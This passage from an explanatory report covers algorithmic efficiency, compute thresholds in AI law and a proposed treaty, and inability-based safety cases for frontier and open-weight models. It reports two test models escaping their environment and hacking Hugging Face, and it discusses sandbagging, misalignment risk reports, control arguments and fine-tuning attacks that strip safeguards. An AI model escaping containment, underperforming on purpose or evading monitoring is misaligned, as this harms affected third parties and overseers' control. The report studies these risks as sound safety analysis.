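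Epoch AI's and METR's capability indices show no break at the same point. Three METR researchers suggested in December that models also differ in how well they use long answers, and that benchmark scores can therefore rise without much change in loss. This is a hypothesis from a research note, but it is consistent with the comparison of GPT-4o and o3.

A different METR study, summarized in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), supports a milder acceleration. It found that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI doing AI research. If computing power kept growing at the same rate, the rate of gains from better methods must have more than doubled.

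The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), doubts that AI systems doing research caused the speed-up. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. Both companies may have had the same one-time speed-up from large-scale reinforcement learning, at different times. In that case progress would continue at a faster but steady rate, whereas AI systems doing research that improves those systems could keep accelerating it. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, accepts that extra AI labor has roughly doubled the pace but thinks a shortage of computing for experiments could still slow it. There is only about a year of data on Anthropic's faster pace, which is too little to tell which forecast is right.

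### A worked example

Suppose that training a model with some dangerous capability takes 10^26 FLOP today and costs $100 million. The table shows how much compute the same capability would need later if that requirement fell at each of three rates: the sixfold gain of Ho and colleagues, the older estimate of a halving every eight months, and the 1.9-fold yearly gain implied by Patel and Han's small models. The prices also assume that the amount of computing a dollar buys grows by 30 percent a year.

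| | Sixfold a year | Halving every eight months | 1.9-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP after one year | 1.7 × 10^25 | 3.5 × 10^25 | 5.3 × 10^25 |
| FLOP after two years | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^25 |
| FLOP after three years | 4.6 × 10^23 | 4.4 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 |
| Price after three years | $210,000 | $2.0 million | $6.8 million |
| Time until 10^25 FLOP is enough | 15 months | 27 months | 3.6 years |
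| Margin lost per year on a fixed budget | 3.0 bits | 1.9 bits | 1.3 bits |

After three years, the fastest and slowest estimates differ by a factor of 32. A small company could pay for the training run out of an ordinary budget at the fast rate, but would still need large outside investment at the slow rate. The row for 10^25 FLOP shows how long it could take such a model to fall below the threshold in the EU's AI Act.

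The sixfold column is probably too pessimistic about the third year if many improvements work best at large scale, because by then the capability needs a much smaller run. It could be too optimistic about the first year if the acceleration of 2026 came from better methods and continues. None of the columns includes distillation or a jump like Brunborg's. However, the prices cover only the final training run. A developer starting from nothing would also have to pay for staff, data and failed experiments, and learn methods that the leading companies don't publish.

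### How long others take to catch up

The time between a capability's first appearance and its arrival in an open-weight model is easier to measure, because it doesn't require estimating training compute. In 2024 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had matched the best closed ones on several benchmarks after 5 to 22 months. In October 2025 it put the average lag on its capability index at about three months. The methods differ, so the lag may have shortened by less than the difference between these figures.

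A three-month lag is shorter than the efficiency estimates predict for a developer with a much smaller budget than the leader's. A developer with a tenth of the leader's budget has 3.3 bits to make up, which would take 13 months at the fastest rate in the table and two and a half years at the slowest. Even at the fastest rate, a three-month lag corresponds to a budget only about 40 percent smaller than the leader's. Either the best open-weight developers have nearly as much compute as the leaders, which is unlikely for most of them, or they are saving effort in ways the estimates don't include, such as distillation and copying published methods. Their models may also do better on familiar benchmarks than in real use, in which case the true lag is longer.

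Epoch AI made a similar comparison for models small enough to run on a single gaming graphics card costing around $2,500. In August 2025 such models matched the world's best models of 6 to 12 months earlier, though Epoch AI cautioned that developers may tune small models more closely to the benchmarks. This lag reflects the cost of running a model, since someone else has already paid to train it, so it is more relevant to claims about what a misuser can afford. It also depends on companies continuing to publish their weights, which they could stop doing even if computing keeps getting cheaper.

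## Training compute thresholds in law and in proposed agreements

Several governments decide whether to scrutinize an AI model based on the number of operations used to train it. The safety argument for such a threshold rests on two claims: a model trained with fewer than X operations is not dangerous enough to need scrutiny, and only a few developers can afford to exceed X, so a regulator can supervise all of them.

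Better algorithms undermine the claim that training runs below the compute threshold are harmless, because developers can then build a dangerous model without reaching the threshold. Cheaper chips and growing budgets undermine the claim that few developers can exceed the threshold. Cheaper chips don't affect the first claim, since a run of 10^24 operations produces the same model whether it costs $10 million or $10,000.

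The regulator has more companies to supervise, and burdens some harmless ones, when many developers can exceed X training operations. When a dangerous model takes fewer than X operations to train, nobody has to examine it, and the regulator may not know it exists.

The world already has enough chips that more than a few organizations could probably exceed the thresholds now in use. Epoch AI estimates that the equivalent of 16 million Nvidia H100 chips were running at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million of these. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 32,000 H100s three months at 40 percent of their top speed. That is 0.2 percent of the total, though few owners have that many chips connected in one place and the staff to use them. Kumar and Manning forecast in 2025 that 45 to 148 models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028, and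 103 to 306 would exceed 10^25.

### The rules and who can change them

| Rule | Level in operations | Main duties above it | Who can change the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks | The Commission, unless the European Parliament or the Council objects |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Publish a report on each new model, report serious incidents | The legislature, with yearly advice from a state department |
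| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 10^26 | Publish a report on each model, report serious incidents within 72 hours | The legislature |
| US Executive Order 14110, revoked in 2025 | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Report training plans, security measures and test results to the government | The Secretary of Commerce |

The EU's rule is the most flexible. A developer whose model exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations can argue that it poses no "systemic risk", the Act's term for risk large enough to affect society as a whole. The Commission can also impose the duties for systemic-risk models on a model below the threshold, on grounds such as its capabilities or number of users. The Act directs the Commission to amend the threshold when better algorithms or more efficient hardware make that necessary. Under its preamble, computing used to generate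 synthetic training data counts toward the total.

California and New York combine the compute threshold with a revenue test. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) explains that New York's heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. California uses the same figure. The revenue test protects small companies if training becomes cheap, but it doesn't extend the laws to dangerous models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) puts New York's fines at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has passed a similar law that starts in 2027.

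Neither state can adjust its threshold as easily as the EU. California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature each year on whether to update the definitions, starting by January 1, 2027, but the legislature doesn't have to act on the advice. California bills usually take effect the following January (Moses 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*), so even a prompt correction could arrive a year late. At the fastest measured rate of algorithmic progress, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance would fall by a factor of six in that year.

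In 2026 the debate in California was mostly about parts of SB 53 other than its compute threshold. In late July, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed the incident, though no rule required it to. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. This seems to be because most of the law's incident categories require death, injury or catastrophic harm. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI now wants the law to cover models still in training or evaluation.

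In November, California published recommendations that go further. They include baseline standards for all AI companies, independent testing and the power to order an emergency shutdown, according to the governor's press release *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). If "all" means every developer regardless of training compute, the 10^26 threshold would matter much less.

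### What a first filter can and can't do

Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab at the AI company Cohere, made the best-known case against these rules in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Hooker concludes that thresholds as governments now use them are shortsighted and likely to fail, because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly.

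Much of the evidence comes from small models that beat larger ones. Meta's Llama 3 8B outperformed Falcon 180B, which has more than 20 times as many parameters and had appeared only seven months earlier. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per training token, Llama 3 8B took about 7 × 10^23 operations to train and Falcon 180B about 4 × 10^24. Hooker also points to gains that take little compute, from better data, further training and access to tools. Nobody can say what is special about 10^25 or 10^26 operations, because researchers can't reliably predict which abilities will appear at which scale.

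Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler had conceded much of this two months earlier. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), they call training compute an imperfect proxy for risk and advise against using it alone to decide what safety measures a developer must take. They defend it as an initial filter for choosing which models regulators should examine more closely. Compute suits this purpose because it broadly tracks capability, developers can estimate it before training, and outsiders can check it. It also tracks cost, so the filter mostly spares developers with little money. Capability tests would be a better guide to danger, but a regulator can't run them until there is a model to test.

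Critics and defenders of the thresholds both expect governments to revise the figures, and neither group treats compute as a measure of danger. They disagree about how much harm a bad filter does. The defense is stronger for harmless models that exceed the threshold, because closer examination will show that they are harmless and the mistake adds only some paperwork. A dangerous model that stays below the threshold gets no closer examination that could correct the mistake. Most of Hooker's examples are capable models that stay below.

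DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, one of the most capable open-weight models of early 2025, also fell below the EU threshold. DeepSeek built it on V3, which took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train by the same rule of thumb, or about a third of the threshold. R1's later training was not enough to make up the difference. The Commission could still have designated such a model as having systemic risk, but California's law gives the state no similar power.

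Developers can also make models more capable in ways that a count of training operations leaves out. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) examines several, including reusing an existing model and using more compute when the model runs. It still finds thresholds useful, mainly because they are an easy, if imperfect, way to identify potentially dangerous systems in advance. Lawmakers can close some of the gaps by changing what they count. For example, the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model, if their compute cost exceeded $5 million.

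Compute used while a model runs is harder to include in a threshold, because a developer can't know in advance how long users will let the model reason. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that governments were basing their laws on the growth of pretraining just as companies were turning to reasoning for further gains. A filter based on training compute works best when the most capable models also have the largest training runs. This was roughly true in 2023, when the EU's negotiators settled on 10^25 FLOP and GPT-4 was one of very few models above it.

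### Claude models below 10^26 operations

Kaplan disclosed in December that most Claude models released in 2026, including some at the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took considerably fewer. This is the strongest evidence so far that the approximation is getting worse. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, adds that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish has confirmed that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after the main run. California's threshold also counts that later training, so the two figures cover roughly the same thing.

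If so, most of Anthropic's 2026 models are not frontier models under California's law or New York's. If Anthropic has trained even one model above 10^26 operations, it is a frontier developer and both laws still apply to it, but it would have to publish reports only on new models above that threshold. Anthropic publishes such reports anyway. A less cautious company that learned to train equally capable models and always stopped at 9 × 10^25 operations would have no obligations under either law, however large its revenue.

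How serious this is depends on which Claude models exceed the threshold, which Anthropic hasn't said. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov points out that Kaplan's statement covers only "most" of the year's models, so the strongest may have used more compute. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's top models, Mythos and Fable, exceed 10^26, that Opus 5.5 probably does too, and that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 fall below it. Nesov had earlier estimated 3 × 10^26 for the Opus 4 series and has now lowered that estimate, so the new guesses also call for caution.

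On Nesov's reading, the 10^26 threshold still covers the most dangerous models of 2026, but it would not for long. A capability that takes 3 × 10^26 operations today would fall below the threshold after a threefold gain in efficiency. That gain would take about seven months if efficiency improves sixfold a year, or about 20 months at the slow rate measured on small models. If backslashN's more pessimistic reading is right, some frontier models are already below the threshold.

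Lowering the threshold to 10^25 operations would extend its useful life by at least a year. Anthropic has proposed that level in a draft federal bill. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports an objection from David Sacks, formerly an AI adviser to the Trump administration, that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. On November 30 Sacks said the threshold was about 100 times below the training compute of leading models, which he put at roughly 10^27 operations, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. Kaplan's disclosure four days later weakens that argument considerably. Some models that advanced the frontier were trained with just under 10^26 operations, less than ten times the proposed threshold.

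Sacks's worry about small companies is still reasonable, since the price of 10^25 operations will keep falling. A revenue test like California's would address much of that worry. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports a different complaint from safety advocates, who say the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop.

The disclosure also gives regulators more reason to expect that a fixed threshold will miss capable models. Forecasts such as Kumar and Manning's rely on outside estimates of training compute. If those estimates are too high for other companies, as they have been for Anthropic, fewer models will exceed the thresholds than forecasters expected, and the models below them will be more capable than expected. A threshold can still help a regulator find large developers, but it can no longer support the claim that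 models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations are too weak to examine.

### Thresholds as caps

Some proposals would ban training above a compute threshold. In November 2025, Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that argues for halting work on superintelligence, published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, and further training of an existing model above 10^23. They would monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24 and leave smaller ones alone. People could keep using existing models that the members considered safe.

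The cap is one hundredth of California's threshold, and training GPT-4 took about 20 times as much compute as the cap allows. To enforce it, governments would track AI chips and require owners to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s in a declared, monitored facility. Running at 40 percent of top speed, 16 H100s would take about 18 days to perform 10^22 operations and about five years to reach the cap of 10^24. Someone with a cluster just under the limit could therefore train small models unobserved, but would approach the cap only slowly.

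The draft treaty's safety argument relies much more heavily than California's law on the claim that small runs are harmless. If a dangerous model falls below California's threshold, its developer avoids a reporting duty, but a dangerous model below the treaty's cap could be the kind of system that the signatories had agreed never to build. Better algorithms are therefore the main threat to the cap. If they kept improving at the rates measured so far, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^24 after 2.6 years at the fastest rate and after about seven years at the slowest.

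The draft therefore also restricts research. It would prohibit work that advances toward superintelligence, including work on more efficient training, and work that makes the agreement harder to verify, such as methods for training on scattered or ordinary hardware. If a ban cut progress to a quarter of its past rate, those 2.6 to seven years would become 10 to 29 years.

Such a ban would be much harder to verify than a limit on chips, because many useful experiments use very little compute. The largest runs in Patel and Han's study of data and training recipes used 10^19 operations, which 16 H100s could finish in under half an hour. Inspectors would have to watch researchers and rely on whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that new methods could weaken the agreement.

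The cap would slow some research, though. Researchers who can't legally do large training runs would find it harder to recognize and test changes that help mainly at large scale. Such changes account for most of the past gain that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct. Nobody knows how much progress the cap would prevent, and AI systems that can do research might find other ways to make that progress.

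A proposal called Plan A, as backslashN describes it, would make advances in algorithms public, on the reasoning that governments would monitor every cluster big enough to make dangerous use of them. Publication would prevent a secret project from getting ahead by finding a method that everyone else lacked. But it would also give any secret project the best methods, so the plan's safety depends almost entirely on governments finding the chips.

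Kaplan's disclosure is therefore a bigger problem for Plan A than for the MIRI draft. If planners assumed that a frontier model needs 10^27 operations and the true figure is 10^26, a hidden project needs a tenth as many chips as they thought. Another commenter on backslashN's post concludes that hidden projects are easier than the plan's designers supposed, and that a pause could not last as long. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities take. Nesov estimates that new methods have cut the compute needed for a given capability about threefold since Anthropic trained Fable 5, but that matching that model would still take 10^26 operations.

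A run of that size is difficult to hide. Finishing it in three months would take 32,000 H100s, which would draw around 45 megawatts and have to be bought or rented from a supplier. A run of 10^24 operations would need only about 320 chips for three months and less than half a megawatt, no more than some large office buildings use. Monitoring large clusters can work while dangerous models need tens of thousands of chips, but it offers little protection once a few hundred are enough. If research continues in the open at past rates, that change would again take between 2.6 and about seven years. The treaty's 16-chip limit would still apply to a cluster of 320, so inspectors would still be looking for clusters of that size.

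## Safety cases that rely on a model or a misuser being unable

Compute thresholds sort models by the amount of computation used to train them. A developer can learn more by testing the finished model. If the model fails at tasks that a dangerous system could do, the developer can argue that it is too weak to cause serious harm. This is called an inability argument, and AI companies have relied on it more than on any other safety argument.

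Companies that publish a model's weights often make a related argument. They remove a dangerous ability from the model and claim that a misuser couldn't afford to restore it. Both arguments rest on tests, and the testers usually spend much less than a determined misuser could.

### The steps of the argument

Developers set out such arguments in a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the method to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Engineers there are supposed to keep a safety case up to date until they retire the system.

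*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard form of an inability argument. A red team, which thinks like an attacker, lists ways that the model or its users could cause a catastrophe if nothing restrained them. Testing directly whether a model can help build a weapon would be dangerous, so the team designs safer proxy tasks that any model capable of the dangerous task could also do. The developer then shows that the model fails the proxy tasks, even after fine-tuning (further training on examples of the right answers).

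In these safety cases, the developer argues that a model is safe because harm requires capability Y and tests with effort E did not reveal Y. The developer also has to defend the assumptions that fine-tuning brings out whatever ability the model has, that the model will not gain the ability later, and that the red team is roughly as inventive as real attackers.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out a safety case of this kind for hacking. It starts with the easiest ways a model could do harm, because a model that can't manage those is unlikely to manage anything harder. In the main example, a person with no technical skill uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The proxy tasks for this attack are capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player proves success by finding a hidden string of characters. Ideally, the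 developer also measures how well human novices and cybersecurity apprentices do on the exercises. The model passes if it can't raise a novice to the level of an apprentice.

Goemans and colleagues also list ways the argument could fail. A developer rushing to release a model might choose tasks that the model happens to do badly, and governments may keep the most relevant attack methods secret. A future model might also fail on purpose (sandbagging), though Goemans and colleagues thought this very unlikely for the models of 2024.

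Clymer and colleagues think inability arguments can be very strong for weak models. Almost nobody worries that GPT-2, a language model from 2019, could cause a catastrophe, whatever software people add to it. But Clymer and colleagues give these arguments their lowest rating for powerful systems, since a model that could automate half of a large economy's cognitive work would probably have some dangerous abilities. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) similarly forecast that early safety cases would rely on inability and later ones would need a different argument.

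### What the testers could afford

Testers have a budget and a deadline, which limit the effort E they can put into repeated attempts, fine-tuning and building scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and manages its work. When they stop, they have shown that their own methods did not bring out the capability at that level of effort. It is reasonable to conclude that misusers who spend about as much and use similar methods would also fail, but the tests provide little evidence about a group that spends a hundred times more.

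A failed capability test is also less informative than a known attack on a cipher. Cryptographers know how much computation the best published attack takes, so they can calculate a margin from it. If a capability first appears at effort E*, the margin against a misuser who can apply effort B is log2(E*/B). Testers who don't find the capability at effort E can't calculate this margin, because they know only that E* seems to be larger than E. It could be twice as large or a million times as large.

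Forkast describes a test in which Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had ten attempts and a limit of 100 million tokens. A model that succeeds at a dangerous task once in a hundred attempts would fail all ten attempts in such a test about 90 percent of the time, and the testers would probably report that it couldn't do the task. A misuser who let it try 500 times would have a better than 99 percent chance of at least one success. Repeated attempts help only a misuser who can recognize a success and whose failures don't alert anyone, so they matter more for some kinds of harm than others.

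Goemans and colleagues propose matching the testing effort to the attacker's capability. Modest effort may be enough to rule out that a model helps novices. For more capable attackers, testers should add tools, scaffolding and fine-tuning, and continue until further work brings little improvement. Even that may not be enough for a state, which could have a private collection of software flaws that would be better training data than anything the testers have.

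Clymer and colleagues suggest setting the warning threshold well below the dangerous level of ability. They call the distance between a model's present ability and the dangerous level a margin of safety, and propose measuring it with easier versions of the dangerous task, so that testers can see a model improve before it succeeds at the task itself. A test that every model fails completely can't measure this margin. According to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, every publicly evaluated model scored 0 percent on the hacking test CyScenarioBench at the end of 2025. Closed frontier models have since begun to score above zero, and testers could not have told from the earlier results how soon that would happen.

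Developers can also put more effort into drawing out a model's dangerous capabilities. Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers trained one to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that this model was still weaker than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" level of risk in both fields. This is a much better test than asking the released model a few hundred questions, because the testers had more skill and computing power than most misusers. But the weights are still available, so the conclusion also has to hold against training methods invented after the test.

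Few other developers seem to have gone this far. A month earlier, *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no sign in public disclosures that the leading open-weight developers tested their models rigorously.

### Retesting after a fixed interval

The first safety frameworks from AI companies accounted for test results going out of date. Each company promised to retest once effective compute, which counts both larger training runs and better algorithms, had grown by a fixed multiple. The last column shows how long that growth would take at the 25-fold yearly rate estimated for the largest developers.

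| Framework | Growth in effective compute before a new test | Other trigger | Time for that growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Fourfold | Every three months | 5 months |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Twofold | A major algorithmic breakthrough | Under 3 months |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | Sixfold | Three months of progress in fine-tuning | 7 months |

A developer that retests a model after every fourfold increase needs its tests to raise an alarm at least one fourfold increase before the model becomes dangerous. Otherwise the model could become dangerous between two tests, before any test has raised an alarm.

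The other triggers were necessary because a model can improve without a new training run. The 2023 survey of improvements made after pretraining found that many were worth as much as a fivefold increase in training compute, so one good technique could cover Anthropic's whole interval. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced its three-month rule with one that required a new assessment after six months' worth of accumulated improvements. In the same revision, it asked testers to consider what a realistic attacker could achieve with scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting, and to test models without their usual safety training.

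The companies have since moved away from fixed multiples. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework covers any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a capability threshold that existing safeguards don't address. The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework call for regular tests with an alert threshold, which should give warning before a model reaches a critical level. The company may test more often or lower the alert threshold if progress becomes too fast for the warning to come in time. Since February 2026, Anthropic has published periodic risk reports that make the safety case for its models collectively.

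The change makes some sense, because effective compute has become hard to estimate now that so much capability comes from reinforcement learning and other work after pretraining. But the new rule is harder for outsiders to enforce, since the company itself largely judges whether a new model has a "plausible chance" of reaching a threshold. Under the old rule, anyone with good enough data could have checked whether a company had tested its model after a fourfold increase in effective compute.

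The thresholds can also change. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* notes that the company had updated its thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons since the previous report. Readers therefore can't compare the two reports' verdicts without also comparing their thresholds.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic's first two risk reports and their outside reviews show how an inability argument weakens as models improve. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the argument in May and found the evidence inadequate. A survey of how people used the model had too few respondents and poorly framed questions, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

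METR nevertheless agreed with the conclusion. Its own tests indicated that Opus 4.6 couldn't do the research in question, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating any key field. The lack of such reports is useful evidence because the public puts far more effort into using a model than any team of testers can, but it becomes available only after release.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post, summarizes the changes in the next report, which covered models up to July. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low". It also called the risk from automated research low, but with less conviction than before, because the models did so well on its best task-based tests that the tests could no longer show what the models were unable to do.

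In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on October 20, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought that Anthropic was probably right to call the risk low. Their main reason was that the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

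The review was fairly brief and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions. The conclusion is still worrying for later models, because if limited capability is the main thing keeping the risk low, a more capable model needs better safeguards to be as safe as the last one. Anthropic's own argument also depends on limited capability. Its first claim is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and Anthropic concedes that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale.

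By November METR was less sure that Anthropic's models were still below the company's early warning threshold for automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR had much more access for this review than for the October one, including extensive private data. Two weeks later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the capabilities relevant to automated research were also getting harder to measure.

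A developer can lose its inability argument before the model becomes dangerous. Once a model passes most of the tests, the developer can no longer show that it is incapable, even if nobody has shown that it could cause a catastrophe. The developer can write harder tests, which takes time, or switch to what Clymer and colleagues call a control argument, which is that monitoring and other restrictions would stop the model from doing harm even if it tried. The researcher Ajeya Cotra doubts that anyone can confidently set an upper bound on the risk of losing control of AI, even over a period of months (*Evidence about risk should be transparent*, 2026).

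### Safeguards on published weights

A company that has published its model's weights can't make a control argument, because users can run the model unmonitored on their own machines. It also can't withdraw the model if a later test goes badly. Goemans and colleagues therefore think that a safety case for an open model needs more foresight than one for a model its developer can take offline. The UK's AI Security Institute estimates that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months, according to The Decoder, and calls the resulting risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible".

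Most open-weight models are trained to refuse harmful requests. A little fine-tuning can undo this, so researchers have tried to build safeguards that last longer. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) presented a method that trains a model to resist later retraining, and reported that it was the first to withstand the paper's own rigorous red-teaming.

Within months, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) examined this method and another in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* and found both much less durable than the original tests suggested. Small changes in how they ran a test sometimes defeated a safeguard, as did random variation between runs. They advised researchers to limit their claims to attackers and conditions they have carefully defined and tested.

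Cryptographers are poor judges of their own ciphers, and the problem is worse for defenses against retraining because a defense can learn to resist the specific form of retraining its designers use in their tests. A second team that makes an ordinary choice differently may then get a very different result. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) showed that the problem persisted two years later.

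### Leaving the knowledge out

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent a model from learning material that could help someone make biological weapons, rather than training it to hide what it knows. They searched the training text for documents that contained suspicious terms, then used a classifier to judge which of those to remove. The filtering added less than 1 percent to the computation needed for training.

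They then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on filtered text and some on unfiltered text. The filtered models did far worse than the others on tests of the dangerous subjects and equally well on unrelated tests. To see how long this would last, the researchers fine-tuned the models on text about biological threats for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. The filtered models showed substantial resistance to this fine-tuning throughout that range, over ten times as much as models protected by existing post-training methods.

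This is the best published evidence that a safeguard on open weights can survive more than a trivial attack. Missing knowledge is plausibly harder to restore than a habit of refusing, since someone has to teach the model the subject again. The comparison is unusually clean because the models differed mainly in what the researchers had left out.

O'Brien and colleagues also found that a filtered model can still use dangerous information if someone puts it in the prompt or gives the model a search tool that can find it. This kind of misuse requires no retraining, so the difficulty of retraining the model doesn't prevent it. Filtering protects mainly against people who can't find the information themselves, and O'Brien and colleagues recommend combining it with other defenses.

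Another limitation is that the model has only 6.9 billion parameters, which is tiny by 2026 standards. A larger model might infer some of the missing knowledge from related subjects that the filter left in. The tests also measure weapons-relevant knowledge, not whether anyone could make a weapon.

### The tested budget and the cost of starting again

A misuser can avoid any safeguard, however good, by training a similar model from scratch without it. The cost of that training is therefore an upper limit on the protection a safeguard can give. The usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token allows a comparison between this limit and the largest attack that O'Brien and colleagues tried. The prices assume $1 per 10^18 operations, or $100 million for a run of 10^26 operations.

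| | Tokens | Operations | Time on one H100 chip | Price of computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest fine-tuning test | 300 million | 1.2 × 10^19 | 9 hours | $12 |
| Training the model from scratch | 550 billion | 2.3 × 10^22 | 1.8 years | $23,000 |

The test covers misusers willing to spend about $12 on computing. Training from scratch costs about 1,800 times as much, a difference of 11 bits. The experiment can't show how much spending between those two amounts would overcome the filtered model's resistance. The amount is probably well below the cost of training from scratch, because a misuser would start with a model already trained on the language and most of the science.

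The $12 figure makes the safeguard look weaker than it is, because a misuser would also need suitable text, the skill to run the training and a way to tell whether the model's new answers were correct. People without a scientific background may find these harder to get than the computing power. But these obstacles depend on skill and access, and nobody has measured how large they are.

For a frontier model the upper limit is much higher, but it falls as training gets cheaper. At the fastest measured rate, a capability that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $210,000 in three years, even if nobody has found a way to undo the safeguard. Protection that depends on the cost of retraining therefore can't last longer than the model's lead over what a misuser could train independently.

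### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot was the first developer of a leading open-weight model to publish such a comparison for hacking. In October 2026 it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro and said it would publish the full weights by November 4. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the model is Kimi K3 with much more training after the main run. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company had noticed its models getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws as it increased this later training. The improvement came partly from security material in general training data and partly from security tasks in reinforcement learning.

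Moonshot removed security-related data from both stages before the release but kept general coding tasks. It then gave the model recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel, and counted how many it could exploit within three attempts. The released version solved 81 percent of the tasks, compared with 90.5 percent for a version trained with that data included.

That is a small reduction for a safeguard. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the older K3 had solved only 33.3 percent. The additional training would therefore have raised the score by about 57 points, and removing the data reduced that gain by fewer than 10. K3's weights were released only three months earlier. If scores kept rising at that pace, the cuts delayed the spread of hacking ability by a few weeks at most.

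The result is much weaker than O'Brien and colleagues' result, probably because the developers were trying to remove different things. Knowledge about biological weapons depends on particular facts, and a filter can find most of the documents that contain them. Hacking skill overlaps heavily with programming skill. A model that can read unfamiliar code, find the errors and test its own work has most of what it needs for hacking, and a company that sells a coding model won't remove those abilities.

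The comparison also doesn't measure how much more training the model would need to recover the lost points. It would probably need little, since it already solves four-fifths of the tasks. Users can also allow it more than three attempts.

Moonshot defended the release differently, arguing that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been available for at least three months, so publishing the weights would not advance the most dangerous existing capabilities. This is a claim about what the release adds, and it can be true even if the model is quite capable of harm. But companies supervise the use of their closed models, so a weaker model without supervision could still help a misuser more.

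On the same test, DeepSeek's rival open model V4.1-Flash solved 85.7 percent of the tasks, more than the version of K3.1 Pro that Moonshot released. A misuser hindered by Moonshot's cuts can download DeepSeek's model instead of undoing them or training a new model. In practice, a safeguard can't hinder a misuser by more than the effort of switching to the best unprotected model, and for hacking in late 2026 that effort was close to zero.

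## Limits on what a model can compute without writing it down

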